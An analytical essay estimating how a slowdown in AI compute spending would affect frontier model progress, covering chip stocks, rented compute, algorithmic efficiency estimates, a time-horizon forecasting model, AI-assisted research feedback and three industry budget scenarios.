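Existing chips keep running after spending stops growing. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, so about 67 of every 100 units in use at the end of that year were new. If companies spent the same amount the next year, and a dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing, they would add another 99 units and double the stock. Half the spending would add 50 units. Total compute would fall only if companies spent too little to replace the chips that wear out, and few chips are close to wearing out because companies bought most of them recently.

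A lab that rents its compute has less protection. If its budget halves and rents stay the same, it immediately loses half its machines. But the machines still exist, and their owner, or lenders after a default, may lower the rent or find a lab with more money. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips. The best models could therefore keep improving even as weaker labs gave up training.

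Labs can also move compute between uses, but the gains are limited. Anthropic's free access cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, so ending it would have added at most 11% to the compute for research. Each dollar of compute that served Anthropic's paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, so a lab short of cash would want to move compute from research to customers instead. But if slow adoption left a lab with too few customers to use all the machines it had reserved, it could use the spare ones for research without losing sales, although it would still owe the rent.

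A lab with less money for research can protect its final training runs, which Epoch AI estimates took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. With half the budget, OpenAI could have kept all of these runs by cutting its spending on experiments from $4.5 billion to $2 billion. Customers might not have noticed for a release or two, but later models would have suffered because OpenAI would have tested fewer ideas for them.

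Followers might lose less than leaders if money became scarce. Denain and Wu note that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leaders can copy the result for a fraction of the cost. Anthropic says, for instance, that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Followers should then spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are left out of the training costs, though that figure is probably too low.

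### How much can cheaper methods do?

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability level with less training compute. If this year's method needs a third of last year's compute for the same result, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates of the yearly gain, which differ partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain |
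|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first and main phase of training), small models | 1.5× |
| Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5× |
| Reaching the accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 model, in pretraining | 2.5× (700-fold in seven years) |
| Pretraining, a broader set of models | 3× |
| All phases of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× |
| All phases of training, 2026 estimate | 10× |

The pretraining estimates leave out improvements in the later training phases, which teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. The broader estimates include them but are less certain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the estimate of 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to 37.

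Efficiency and compute multiply. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 12-fold. With a frozen budget and chips that improve 1.49 times a year, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold. Benchmark scores have tended to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, so the right comparison uses logarithms:

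$$\frac{\ln(1.49 \times 3)}{\ln(4 \times 3)} \approx 0.60$$

The lab would keep about 60% of its former pace. The table's lowest estimate of efficiency growth gives 45%, and its highest gives 73%. But these figures depend on researchers continuing to find better methods just as quickly with much less compute than they had expected.

### When better methods need bigger experiments

Researchers have to test promising ideas, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If the need for large experiments limits the search for better methods, a lab that stops buying compute will be slower both to scale up its models and to find better methods.

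Whitfill and colleagues work out what would follow. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. The research organisation METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

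The model's first equation makes the time horizon $Y$ depend on training compute $C$ multiplied by efficiency $A$. In the second equation, efficiency improves faster when experiments get more compute, $E$. A positive $\beta$ means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. After a short adjustment, efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates until 2025, and in this model those rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, the logarithm of the time horizon also grows half as fast.

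To get a forecast, they used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, reported in September 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. They then assumed that compute would keep growing at the projected 2029–30 rate. AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that do so 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones slip further because more of the road to them lies after the slowdown. (The data end in 2025 and OpenAI has changed its spending plans since, so the delays are more informative than the dates.)

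Two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, support the first equation. Each family includes models trained by the same methods with different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off slightly at the top. If the levelling is real, the projected delay in reaching week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

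The second equation is more contestable because it leaves out researchers, whether human or AI. The model therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own methods ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. If human researchers are added and their number grows 1.6 times a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simpler version. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), METR expected a milder effect, with compute limits slowing the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and more investment in methods making up part of the difference.

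Nobody has measured how easily researchers can make up for missing compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt, based on changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, as inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly give some teams more compute and others more staff, or at least ask managers what they could achieve with twice as much of either. In the table above, efficiency improved by 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times for small models, which is some evidence that methods and scale are linked. Improvements that work best in large training runs are worth less to a lab that can't afford larger runs.

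If efficiency gains slowed in proportion to compute, a lab with a frozen budget would progress at about 29% of its former pace, compared with 60% if researchers were unaffected.

### Could AI researchers replace the missing money?

AI that does AI research could help with both problems by finding cheaper methods and making better use of each experiment. Labs already report large effects, but the figures are self-reported:

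- Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, a Claude model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

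Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers also estimated their own gains, and put them at 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since a longer program isn't necessarily better.

To fully replace growing budgets, AI would have to keep progress accelerating while human staff and compute stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each gain in AI capability would have to add to research effort for this to happen. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and assume that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by the same percentage. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points, so each point would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each improvement to produce a larger one.

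The actual figure looks lower than the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

Feedback below the threshold still helps. At a gain of 9% per point, a 10% improvement in methods would eventually lead to another 6% or so through better AI researchers, then about 4%, and so on, adding up to roughly 25%. This is a rough extension of the model, and it overestimates the total if the fourfold figure is too high. Still, AI would considerably increase the progress possible on a fixed budget, though not enough to make up for the lack of budget growth. Cunningham and colleagues expect the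 gain per point to rise, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The limits may lie in the parts of research that AI can't speed up. If training has two steps that each cost $50 million and AI makes the first almost free, the total falls to about $50 million and stays there until AI can improve the second. Some gains also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a related argument, that as a lab puts more compute and agents into a problem, a larger share of the work is repetition and waste.

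AI systems that do research also need compute, which is what the money is meant to buy. Even Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds the condition "given enough compute" when it describes where the trend could lead. A lab that replaces staff with AI saves on wages, which are a smaller expense than compute, but needs more chips. Replacing staff with AI would help most if the AI made each experiment much more informative, but the labs' figures mostly measure coding speed.

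### Three budgets

The table compares three paths for the whole industry's spending over three years. It uses the stock of 100 units from the earlier example, ignores worn-out chips, and assumes that frontier labs keep the same share of the total. The last two columns show the industry's progress over those three years, measured in months at the first path's pace. One column assumes that methods become three times as efficient every year regardless of compute, while the other assumes that these efficiency gains slow in proportion to compute.

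| Spending | Chips in use after three years | Progress if methods keep improving | Progress if methods slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 1.7 times a year | 18 times as many | 36 months | 36 months |
| Stays flat | 5.7 times as many | 29 months | 22 months |
| Halves, then stays flat | 3.3 times as many | 26 months | 15 months |

(The table counts chips by computing power.)

Flat spending would leave the best models 7 to 14 months behind where they would otherwise have been, and halving the budget would leave them 10 to 21 months behind. The true delay is probably between the two columns, because compute for experiments clearly matters but researchers and AI tools can make up for some of it. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the adjustment would also be fairly quick, so a lab couldn't rely for years on ideas it had already tested.

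The delay would keep growing after the third year. By then the flat-spending industry's stock of chips would be growing about 1.6-fold a year, and that growth would eventually slow to 1.49-fold, the rate at which the chips themselves improve. Physical limits could shorten the delay by making the first path unreachable. If memory or power held the industry to 10 times as many chips instead of 18, the money would have bought less progress, so losing it would cause a shorter delay.

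A single lab could fare much worse than the industry. If a lab that rents all its compute and has been growing it fourfold a year loses half its budget while rents stay the same, it will have only 1.7 times as much compute after three years. Its progress over those three years would equal 18 months at its old pace if methods kept improving, and about four months if they slowed with its own compute.
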